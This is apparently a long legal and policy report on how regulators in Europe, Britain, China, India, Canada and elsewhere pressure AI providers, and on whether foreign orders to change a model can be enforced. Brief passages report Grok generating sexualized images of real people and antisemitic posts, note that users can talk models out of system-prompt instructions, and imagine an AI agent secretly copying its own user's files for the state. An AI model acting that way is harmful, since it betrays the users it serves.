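In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said OpenAI had not properly informed users, had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, with fuller privacy notices, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. The order changed the terms of the service much more than it changed the model's answers.

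The Garante had issued a similar order in February 2023 against Luka, the San Francisco company behind the companion chatbot Replika. It was worried about children and emotionally vulnerable users, and it criticized sexual replies that were unsuitable for minors. Luka restricted sexual role-play for users worldwide around the same time, though it isn't clear that the order was the reason.

In January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The companies had told the regulator that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

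OpenAI had no European headquarters in 2023, so the Italian authority could act alone. Ireland's authority would now normally lead a case against OpenAI, although another authority can take urgent measures for up to three months. The EU's data protection board said in December 2024 that if a developer had trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority might order it to erase the dataset or even the model. Erasing the model would affect users everywhere unless the developer had trained a separate one for Europe.

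### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services that carry other people's content or help users find it. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", placing an AI chatbot in the Act's strictest tier for the first time (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reports 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to September on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page.

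OpenAI must assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, mental health and elections. OpenAI can reduce them by, for example, changing ChatGPT's design or algorithms. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine OpenAI and order it to fix the breach. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

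It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), two lawyers who had argued for such a designation since 2023 explain that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many chats involve no web search. They compare it to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. The chat function might still fall under the rules as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

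Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue for wider coverage. They think even a model working from memory acts as a search engine, because it answers open questions with information drawn from much of the internet. They also think the catalogue of user-made chatbots resembles an online platform. The first argument stretches the law's definition of a search engine, which refers to searching websites. The second is stronger, because the catalogue does distribute what users have made.

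National authorities can also use the DSA to send orders about particular illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reports that the Irish company received no such orders in 2025 and no orders for information about users.

In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings under the Act against X over another chatbot, Grok, which had produced sexualized images of real people, including children. It was investigating whether X had assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to its social network, which was already a designated platform.

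### Online safety law in Britain

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act covers chatbots that search the web, let users share content with each other or generate pornography. It left out some simpler chatbots, and in February 2026 the government promised to close that gap.

Ofcom can order a company to take particular steps and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a court to make payment companies or internet providers cut the service off. It opened an investigation into X over the Grok images on 12 January 2026. Within days X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. It also blocked users from generating such images in countries where they are illegal. Several governments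 were pressing X at the time, so the changes can't be attributed to Ofcom alone.

### Content rules in China and India

China regulates what models say much more directly. Since August 2023, rules from the Cyberspace Administration of China have required generative AI services for the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values". A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. Under a 2024 technical standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

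If a foreign service breaks these rules, the regulator can have it blocked. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the rules took effect, after warning developers that they needed a Chinese licence. A developer that doesn't offer its chatbot in China has little reason to retrain it for the Chinese regulator.

India's government can order companies to block online content, and platforms that fail to meet their legal duties can lose their protection from liability for what users post. On 2 January 2026 the IT ministry told X to remove unlawful Grok images, review how the chatbot processed prompts and generated output, including its safety guardrails, and report back within 72 hours. No government has publicly come much closer to ordering a change in how a foreign chatbot behaves, though the ministry relied on X's duties as a social network.

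### The secret British order to Apple

The best precedent for a secret order to change a product concerns encryption. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's iCloud backups, photos and files on the user's devices. Apple can't read the data and so can't produce it in response to a warrant.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had ordered Apple to be able to read users' end-to-end encrypted iCloud data. The order was a *technical capability notice*, which requires a company to be able to assist with future surveillance warrants. It reportedly covered users worldwide. Later that month Apple began withdrawing the encryption feature, Advanced Data Protection, in Britain but kept it elsewhere. In *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, Martin (2026) writes that Apple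 appears to have effectively complied in this way. If the notice was global, however, withdrawing the feature in one country would have satisfied only part of it.

Apple challenged the government in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The tribunal refused, and in April 2025 it named the parties and the subject of the dispute. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals had brought a separate claim in March.

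The case then became a diplomatic dispute. On 19 August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the British government had issued a new order in September. According to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the new order was reportedly limited to "British users", and nobody outside the case knows whether that means citizens, residents or anyone in the country. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim that month because circumstances had changed. Apple filed a second claim in July 2026.

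Neither side could discuss the notice openly, even in court. The three judges (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) held a public hearing in September, then a private session without the campaigners and a closed session without the campaigners or Apple. A lawyer appointed by the tribunal argued for whoever was absent. Two members of Congress wrote to the judges that Britain had let Apple brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress.

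On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, although the government had argued that admitting this would harm national security. The judges inferred that the government had itself authorized press briefings about the notice, and they thought that anyone with "even a passing interest" already knew about it (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*).

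The terms of the notice are still secret, and the tribunal has not decided whether it is lawful. The NGOs' full hearing was due in December 2026, but the parties now expect to agree on a timetable for one in the first half of 2027. The government says the notice only requires Apple to maintain its existing ability to help the police. That description leaves out the change to Apple's product, because Apple could not maintain that ability for all its British users and also offer them Advanced Data Protection.

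### Could an AI provider receive such a notice?

An AI provider probably counts as a "telecommunications operator" under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. The Act lets the Home Secretary give such an operator a notice, even if it is outside Britain, and require it to do things abroad. The definitions in *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* are broad. A communication can pass "between a person and a thing", which describes a chat with a model quite well, and a service qualifies if it helps people create, manage or store communications. The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) confirms that cloud services count. Website operators count only to the extent that they provide a telecommunications service, so an AI provider could still argue that some features aren't covered.

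The minister must find each notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner must then approve it. The government must also consult the company and consider the cost, technical difficulty and effect on users. For a foreign company, the minister may consider conflicts with its home law. But the trade body techUK, in *The Investigatory Powers Amendment Bill*, warns that secrecy rules could prevent the company from telling its own government about such a conflict.

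A technical capability notice can impose only the duties listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018*, and none of them concerns what a model may say. It could require a provider to build a system that intercepts chats and delivers them in close to real time. The most it can require is the capacity to intercept one in 10,000 of the service's British users at once, which would be 2,000 people for a chatbot with 20 million British users. Services with 10,000 users or fewer are exempt from the interception duties.

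The regulations could still affect how providers design their products. If OpenAI wanted to encrypt saved chats with keys that only users held, a notice might require it to keep a way to read them, if that was reasonably practicable. The company might also have to tell the government before launching the feature. The CLOUD Act agreement would not prevent such a demand.

The regulations come closest to covering a model's behaviour in their duties on hacking, which may require a company to maintain the ability to help the authorities interfere with equipment to obtain information. If a suspect had given an AI agent access to his laptop, the government might want the provider to make the agent secretly copy his files. Nothing in the list clearly rules this out, although a warrant would have to authorize the search and no such case is known. This would be a much more serious change than an extra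 log on a server, because the agent would be working against its own user.

The Act also lets the minister issue a *national security notice*, which can require an operator in the United Kingdom to take any steps the minister considers necessary for national security. Those steps might include changing a model's answers. The notice applies only to operators in the country, so a foreign developer's London subsidiary would be a more likely target than the parent company.

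### Requests and informal pressure

Governments don't always need an order. OpenAI accepts written requests to remove or restrict content if they come from an official email address, explain their legal basis and clearly identify the content. It may tell the affected users unless the law forbids it. This procedure works better for taking down a custom chatbot that impersonates a bank than for stopping ChatGPT from ever criticizing a president, because a request can't identify answers the model hasn't given yet.

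The Global Network Initiative is an alliance of companies, academics and civil society groups. Its guide *Government Interventions in AI* describes five ways governments shape AI: binding rules, softer guidance, investment, procurement and informal influence. Procurement and informal influence may be the easiest to use on a foreign company. A ministry can require changes to a model as a condition of a large contract, or an official can phone the company's local office. If the company gives in, there may be no order for it or its users to challenge in court.

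### How a provider would comply

If a French court ordered OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from drafting fraudulent letters, OpenAI could comply in several ways, some of which would be easier to limit to France than others.

| Method | What the company changes | Can it apply to one country only? |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program blocks some prompts or answers | Yes, fairly easily |
| System prompt | Hidden instructions that the model receives before each chat | Yes, fairly easily |
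| Regional version | A different model, or extra trained weights, for one country | Yes, at a higher cost |
| Retraining | The weights of the main model | No, if every country uses that model |
| Withdrawal | Access to the model or a feature | Yes for a hosted service, no for weights people have downloaded |

A company can apply the first three by checking the user's account details and IP address. But a French user can appear to be in Belgium by using a VPN, which hides a device's location. The court may have to accept that some users will get around the limits, or demand a wider change.

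A filter is probably the quickest way to comply with the French order, but fraudulent letters look a lot like ordinary ones. Suppose French users send 10 million prompts a day and 1,000 of them ask for help with fraud. A filter that caught 95% of these and wrongly blocked 0.1% of the rest would stop 950 fraudulent requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. OpenAI could make the filter less strict, but more fraudulent requests would get through.

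A system prompt is even easier to change, since it is text. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI deleted an instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But a model may misunderstand such instructions, and users can sometimes persuade it to ignore them. A prompt that forbids fraud will also fail if the user presents a fraudulent letter as a genuine request for money.

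Retraining can make a change harder to evade, because the new behaviour does not depend on an instruction or a separate program. But it takes longer and can have side effects, such as making the model less likely to write any letter about money. A developer could keep a separate model for France, but it would then have to test and update two models. If 20 countries issued orders, applying the strictest rule to everyone might be cheaper.

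A model trained to follow one country's rules can also follow them abroad, as some Chinese models show. DeepSeek's R1 avoided some questions that are politically sensitive in China even when people ran the downloaded weights on their own computers, where no filter on the company's website could affect the answers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version that it had retrained to answer them. A developer that has released a model's weights can stop distributing them and block its own chatbot in France, for example, but it can't delete the copies that people there have already downloaded.

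## Can a foreign order to change a model be enforced where the developer is based?

Suppose OpenAI ignores the French order to stop ChatGPT from drafting fraudulent letters. France can penalize the company's business in France, but it would need an American court to make engineers in San Francisco change the model. The court would probably refuse, because courts rarely enforce another state's penalties or regulatory orders.

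### Damages, fines and orders

A private money judgment is much more likely to be enforced. If the victim in Lyon sued OpenAI over the letters and won €50,000 in damages, she could ask a California court to enforce the judgment. Most American states have uniform acts on foreign money judgments. Under these acts, a court checks that the judgment is final, conclusive and enforceable in the country that issued it. The court also hears objections, such as unfair procedure, but it doesn't retry the case. The acts exclude taxes, fines and penalties, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*, so France couldn't use them to collect a €50,000 fine for the same letters.

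A guide by Legal 500 still cites *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892) for this distinction. In that case, the US Supreme Court asked whether a law's purpose was to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. A judge who collected a French fine would be carrying out French government policy. She might first have to decide whether that policy was acceptable, and a refusal on that ground could embarrass both governments. A general rule against collecting foreign fines avoids this problem. American courts have no duty to enforce such fines, but they might still be allowed to.

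An order to change a model isn't a money judgment, but American courts regularly recognize other kinds of foreign judgment as a matter of comity. A court might recognize such an order if the victim had won it in a private lawsuit. If a regulator had issued it, OpenAI could object that France was asking an American court to administer French public law.

Court judgments are easier to enforce between EU countries. EU rules normally require an Irish court to enforce a French civil judgment, including an order to stop doing something, so the victim could pursue OpenAI Ireland in Dublin. But these rules don't cover administrative matters, so a French regulator would need another basis in EU law.

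### Worldwide orders against Google, Facebook and X

The main disputes about how far such orders reach concern search results and social media posts. Equustek, a Canadian hardware company, accused its rival Datalink of using its trade secrets and misleading its customers. Datalink ignored several Canadian court orders and fled the country. Google then removed more than 300 Datalink websites from its Canadian search results but not from its results elsewhere. In June 2014, a court in British Columbia ordered Google to remove them worldwide.

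The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in 2017. It reasoned that most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so removal only in Canada would not stop the harm. EFF's *US Federal Court Rejects Global Search Order* (2017) reports that Google could ask the British Columbia courts to change the order if it could show that the order made it break another country's law.

Google went to California to get that evidence. In *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. He relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. The ruling is a weak precedent because Equustek filed no opposition and Davila found it unnecessary to decide whether the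 order also violated the First Amendment or comity.

The California injunction also did little for Google, because the court in British Columbia refused to change its order. Proskauer's *California Court Enjoins Canadian Court's Global De-Listing Order to Google* (2017) quotes the Canadian judge distinguishing an order that restricts a company's rights from one that requires it to violate the law. American law allowed Google to show the websites but didn't oblige it to. Google had been complying all along, and it had a Canadian business that a Canadian court could punish.

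The EU's Court of Justice has been more cautious about worldwide removal but hasn't ruled it out. CNIL, the French data protection authority, fined Google €100,000 for removing links about individuals only in Europe rather than from every version of its search engine. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the court held that EU law required removal only within the EU, along with measures that at least seriously discouraged people there from finding the links through other versions. Many countries have no right to such removals or weigh privacy against access to information differently, and EU legislators had not chosen to apply their own balance outside the EU. However, the court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

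Nine days later the same court decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, about a post that called an Austrian politician a "corrupt oaf". It held that the EU's law on online services did not stop an Austrian court from ordering Facebook to remove the post worldwide, as long as the order respected international law. The order could also cover later posts with essentially the same meaning, if Facebook could find them without making an independent assessment.

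An Australian judge was more sceptical of worldwide orders. In April 2024, after an attacker stabbed a bishop in Sydney, Australia's eSafety Commissioner told X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove 65 posts containing a video of the attack. X blocked the posts for Australian IP addresses, but Australians with VPNs could still see them. The commissioner wanted X to hide the posts from everyone and obtained a temporary injunction. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp*, Kennett (2024) refused to extend it.

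Kennett accepted that the law aimed to keep the video from everyone physically in Australia, including people using a VPN. But he thought it unreasonable to demand worldwide removal, because an Australian official would then be deciding what people everywhere could see on X. Both sides' experts agreed that an American court would not enforce the injunction. Kennett took that seriously too, since orders a court can't enforce may bring the justice system into disrepute. The commissioner dropped the case the following month.

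### From removing a post to changing a model

An order that covers only French users would raise few of Kennett's objections, because OpenAI could comply with a local filter or system prompt, but an order to retrain the main model would raise all of them. If a Brazilian judge required OpenAI to retrain it under Brazil's racism law, she would be deciding what ChatGPT tells people in Ohio. The answer is less clear if she demands only a local result and the company retrains one model for everybody because that is cheaper, since her order would still affect people in Ohio, but through the company's own choice.

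The Canadian reasoning applies less well to an order to change a model. Google routinely removes websites from its results, and the Supreme Court of Canada thought Google could remove Datalink's without much trouble. Equustek could also name those websites. A court can't list letters that ChatGPT hasn't written yet, so a filter would have to assess each one. This looks a lot like the independent assessment that the Court of Justice did not want to impose on Facebook.

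AI companies may also lack the defence that won Google its injunction in California. Section 230 covers only information "provided by another information content provider". Google linked to websites that Datalink had written, whereas ChatGPT composes its answers. A chatbot that quotes a web page might still qualify for protection. The argument is weak for a letter that the chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt, and OpenAI would probably have to rely on the First Amendment.

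### Ofcom and 4chan

The latest American test of whether a foreign order can be enforced arose under British online safety law. In 2025 Ofcom asked the American message board 4chan for its assessment of illegal content risks and its worldwide revenue. 4chan did not provide them, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus daily penalties that eventually totalled £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly for failing to use age checks to keep children from pornography.

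4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington. Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (2025) describes their claim that enforcing the British law against American companies is unconstitutional. They also argued that Ofcom should have sent its demands through the US–UK mutual legal assistance treaty instead of by email, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void*.

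Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because foreign governments and their agencies are normally immune from suit in the United States. The exception for commercial activity did not apply because Ofcom was acting as a regulator. Contreras said the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). They could still raise their constitutional arguments if Ofcom tried to collect in the United States.

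He also suggested that enforcement might fail, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce penal judgments at all. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), who is 4chan's lawyer, treats these remarks as a victory. They don't bind later courts, but they fit the older law, and Ofcom seems to accept the risk. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, there would be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money".

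By then, companies had paid only two of the eleven fines Ofcom had issued under the Act, according to a report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Four of the sites had blocked British users, and three had changed nothing. These numbers make the Act look weaker than it is, because most companies that Ofcom fines have already resisted for some time. Ofcom had also sent 197 demands for information to businesses with American addresses. The Office of Rep. Warren Davidson (2026), which wants to stop the practice, complains that almost all of those businesses quietly complied.

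Companies with British offices and advertisers have more to lose by ignoring Ofcom. Meta, TikTok and X lost a High Court challenge in London to its demands for detailed content moderation data, as The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026) reports. Meta is also contesting Ofcom's power to base fines on worldwide revenue, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*.

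Ofcom responded to the American complaints by saying that a service with links to Britain must protect its British users wherever the company is based, according to Particle.news' *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue UK Regulator in U.S. Court*. A restaurant chain must likewise follow British hygiene rules in its London branch, and a company that objects to British law can block British visitors from its website. The argument is good if the company can treat British users separately. It is weaker if the company applies one set of rules, or one model, to the whole world, because British law then affects people who have no vote in Britain.

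### American bills and trade threats

Some American politicians want to do more than leave foreign fines uncollected. Their model is the SPEECH Act of 2010, which stops American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fail First Amendment standards. According to R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*, the GRANITE Act, a bill now before Congress, would extend this to foreign censorship laws in general. It would also remove foreign governments' immunity in such cases, so that someone who faced a foreign order could sue, but could win only a declaration that the order is unenforceable.

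An earlier Wyoming bill was harsher, with damages of $1 million per violation or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. It passed the state's House of Representatives, according to ITIF's *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026), but ran out of time. In *The GRANITE Act* (2025, since updated), Byrne expects another attempt in 2027.

Davidson's HOMEFRONT Act, introduced in September 2026, would let Americans sue foreign regulators and ban extradition for breaking a foreign censorship law that conflicts with the First Amendment. It would also stop American officials from helping to investigate such offences. Under the bill, the Justice Department apparently could no longer help even with the account details in the Recife hate speech case.

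Other proposals go beyond speech or target officials personally. The *Protect U.S. Companies from Foreign Regulatory Taxation Act* (Office of Rep. Fitzgerald, 2025) would bar enforcement of judgments under foreign digital market rules against companies "integral to the national interests", which might well include a frontier developer. The *No Censors on our Shores Act of 2025* (Congress Docket, 2025) would deport or exclude foreign officials who censor Americans. None of these federal bills seems to have become law.

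A ban on enforcement would change little, since American courts already refuse to collect most foreign fines. Removing foreign regulators' immunity would matter more, because without it 4chan's lawsuit against Ofcom could have gone ahead. But Ofcom could still ignore an American court's declaration and collect money from a London bank account, much as the Canadian court declined to follow the American injunction Google had won.

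A ban on obeying foreign orders might have more effect abroad. Brussels Signal's *US mulls visa bans and stripping immunity from EU officials* (2026) reports that Republicans were considering such a ban for American platforms, covering EU censorship directives about users in the United States. A company could then tell a European court that compliance was illegal at home, an argument Google couldn't make to the Canadian court. Like existing blocking rules on data, the ban could also expose the company to penalties in both jurisdictions.

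The US government has also used trade threats and visa bans. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. After the European Commission fined X €120 million that December, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions in return, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the United States.

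The European Commission fined X for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. R Street presents the fine as part of a growing censorship threat, but a fine for these failings does not ban anyone's speech. DFRLab thinks Washington's threats of trade retaliation have weakened its own negotiating position. The threats may still discourage European regulators from testing their powers on an American model, though this would be hard to prove.

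### Are a model's answers protected speech?

Courts haven't settled whether the First Amendment protects what a model writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a companion chatbot for her son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida was not prepared at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the question.

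Developers have reasonable arguments for First Amendment protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to display as expression, and a developer makes choices that are at least similar when it trains a model to discuss religion or politics in a certain way. But nobody at the company intends any particular answer or even knows about it, and it is odd to call a sentence someone's speech if no one meant it. The users' right to read is probably the stronger ground, because it doesn't require the model or the developer to be a speaker.

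The First Amendment would protect some kinds of model behaviour much better than others. It doesn't cover fraud, so an American judge's main objection to the French order could be that a filter would also block honest letters. A Brazilian order against calls to discriminate would conflict with the amendment directly. In 1995 a federal court in Washington refused on First Amendment grounds to enforce a British libel judgment, even though that was a private money judgment. An AI agent's actions, such as transferring someone's savings, are harder to describe as speech.

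The amendment also restricts only American authorities. As ITIF points out, foreign governments can still make American companies comply, pay or limit their business in those countries.

### Pressure that needs no American court

A government can put pressure on a foreign company through measures on its own territory, as Brazil did with X in 2024. Justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation. X refused, and in August it closed its Brazilian office, saying that he had threatened its legal representative with arrest. He then ordered internet providers to block X across Brazil. He also had X's fines collected from its accounts and those of Starlink, a separate company that Elon Musk controls. He let X return in October, after it had blocked the accounts, paid its fines and appointed a new representative.

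A subsidiary's money and managers are the obvious targets for enforcement, but a business partner may also be at risk. Closing the subsidiary removes only some of this pressure, because Brazil could still block users' access to the service.

Governments can also put pressure on app stores, because Apple and Google have assets almost everywhere, even if the developer doesn't. After failing to stop DeepSeek from sending Germans' data to China, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported its app to both companies as illegal content in June 2025. Earlier that year, South Korea's regulator had kept DeepSeek out of local app stores for about two months, until the company changed how it handled personal data. Governments can also ban an app from their own devices without finding that the company broke the law, as Australia did with DeepSeek in February 2025.

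Blocking a model can change its behaviour, at least when several countries act together. In January 2026 Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok over sexualized images of real people. Both had restored access by early February, after X restricted the image feature and gave assurances. The two countries probably couldn't have achieved this so quickly without pressure from larger markets.

Blocking also has a downside for the government, because its own citizens lose a service they may depend on for work. A country with a large market has far more leverage than one with a small market, because a developer can more easily give up a few thousand subscribers than maintain a separate model for them.

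### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Canada got OpenAI to make changes in 2026 without issuing any order. On 10 February, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its safety systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff had discussed telling the police, but the company decided that the chats showed no credible or imminent plan, and it contacted the police only after the attack.

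Press reports revealed this later in February. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety staff to Ottawa. After the meeting on 24 February, he said he was disappointed not to have heard of any substantial new measures. Another minister warned that the government would legislate if the company didn't act quickly.

Two days after the meeting, OpenAI set out its changes in a letter. Staff could now refer a user to the police even if the user had not named a target, a method and a time. The company promised Canadian police a direct point of contact and said it would get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, as the shooter had done. It said it would have reported the original account under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April.

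The threat of legislation probably helped, as did the publicity, and their effects are hard to separate. The changes were also much easier to make than retraining a model, because OpenAI changed when its staff report people to the police, and nothing in the letter required ChatGPT to answer differently. Under the looser criteria, the company will send the police more private conversations, including some from people who were never going to hurt anyone. Those users have no order to challenge in court because Canada didn't issue one.

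## Which jurisdictions give meaningful protection?

Blocking rules offer little protection when OpenAI refers someone to the police under its own policies, because there is no legal order to block. When a government does use a legal order, protection depends heavily on the provider's home state. That state may stop foreign investigators from reading chats while having wide powers to read them itself.

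### Six tests

A home state that gives meaningful protection should pass these tests:

- It has a blocking rule that covers the data, with real penalties for companies that break it.
- An independent judge reviews each foreign request before the provider discloses anything.
- It can refuse a request on grounds that protect the user, for example because the prosecution is political or the conduct is legal at home.
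- Users learn of a request and can challenge it in court.
- Its law limits what its own agencies can demand.
- It has a record of refusing or narrowing requests.

Limits on the home state's own agencies protect people from that state. The other tests mostly measure protection from foreign governments, though notice and remedies matter for both. An overall score would be misleading because some countries do very well on one kind of protection and very badly on the other.

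There is little evidence on how often countries refuse or narrow requests, so the table omits that test. The ratings are judgements about the law as written, made on the assumption that each country's communications or privacy law covers chatbots.

| Home state | Blocking rule | Does a local judge see a foreign request for chats? | Grounds for refusal | Notice and remedies | Limits on its own agencies |
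|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Strong for chats, none for account details | Yes, except British and Australian direct orders | Strong, especially for speech | Weak for foreigners | Strong for residents, weak for foreigners |
| Ireland and wider EU | Fair, covers all personal data | Usually for non-EU requests, often not for EU orders | Fair | Fair, but notice often comes late | Fair, varies by country |
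| United Kingdom | Weak | Usually, but not for direct US orders | Fair | Fair | Fair: broad powers, with judicial approval |
| Switzerland | Strong, but looser for EU orders | On appeal | Fair | Strong for treaty requests | Fair, but under revision |
| Canada | Weak | Yes, twice | Fair | Fair | Strong for residents, but under revision |
| Japan | Fair | Yes | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Singapore | Weak | Yes | Fair | Weak | Weak |
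| United Arab Emirates | Weak | Often a prosecutor instead | Fair on paper | Weak | Weak |
| China | Strong | No independent judge | Broad, but political | Weak | Weak |

### Protection from foreign governments

The Brazilian hate speech case shows how much the provider's home state matters. The prosecutor in Recife can't get the man's chats from OpenAI, because his appeals not to serve a religious minority would be legal in the United States. If he had used a Swiss chatbot, the request could succeed, because Switzerland makes it a crime to publicly incite religious discrimination. France has a similar law, so a French provider such as Mistral might also have to hand over his chats after a treaty request.

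Switzerland gives people directly affected by a treaty request better procedural protection than the United States does. They can usually appeal to the Federal Criminal Court before the evidence leaves Switzerland, while in the United States they would normally have no part in the proceedings. Canada also has an extra safeguard, since the authorities need one court order to gather the evidence and another to send it abroad.

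Switzerland makes it a crime to perform official acts for a foreign state, but it recently relaxed this blocking rule for EU orders. Swiss internet companies can now get a permit to answer these orders directly, and permits are fairly easy to obtain, according to Steiger and Von Gunten in the podcast episode *DAT432 E-Evidence* (30 November 2026). Without a permit, sending a user's data to a French judge would be a crime. The permit removes only the criminal risk, so a company still has to consider other law, such as data protection. Permits are not available for orders from American prosecutors.

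Unlike the United States, Canada and Britain have no general ban on disclosing chats. Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act lets the government forbid companies to produce records for foreign courts, but the Balsillie Papers report recommends updating it for digital data and adding civil penalties. Britain has a comparable 1980 law to protect its trading interests, but left the GDPR's Article 48 out of its data protection law after Brexit. British judges still review most treaty requests for content, but an American order under the CLOUD Act agreement can go straight to a British provider.

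Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, and its telecommunications law makes violating it a crime. That protection could be strong, but it is unclear how it applies when one side of the conversation is an AI model. Treaty requests for stored content go through the government, and investigators need a judge's warrant to seize the data.

In Singapore, the Attorney-General must refuse requests that are political or that aim to punish someone for their race, religion or nationality, and a court issues the production order. The United Arab Emirates has similar grounds for refusal, but a prosecutor may decide on a request without an independent judge, and the user has little chance to object.

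China has one of the strictest blocking rules. Companies there may not give foreign police or courts any data stored in China without official approval, whether the data is personal, technical or commercial. If the Recife suspect had used DeepSeek, the prosecutor would have found it at least as hard to get the data from China as from the United States. But the rule protects China's control over evidence, and users benefit only when the government chooses to refuse. The government could hand over a dissident's chats to a friendly government without an independent court considering the request.

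### American intelligence powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American agencies compel American companies to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submitted rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collected. A special court reviewed the rules but did not approve individual targets. The government could then direct a company to provide a target's communications. The government needed a foreign intelligence purpose, but it didn't have to suspect the target of a crime.

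Congress let Section 702 of FISA lapse on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives remain in force until they expire. Companies must still obey them and are protected from lawsuits when they do. They can also challenge a directive before the FISA court, which can hold them in contempt if they lose and refuse to comply. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) says collection must stop on 17 March 2027.

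Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) points out that nobody has yet tested in court whether the programme can run on its yearly certification after the law has lapsed. The government has a good argument that it can, because in 2008 the special court held that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law with similar transition rules survived that law's expiry.

If Congress does nothing, from next March the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An ordinary fraud suspect in Lyon wouldn't qualify, so foreigners would be much better protected than they are now. But Congress may not let the law lapse. According to Sledge, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and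 other critics insist on major reforms first.

The reform critics mention most would require agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. It would not protect a foreigner in Lyon or Recife, whose chats the agencies could still collect and read without one.

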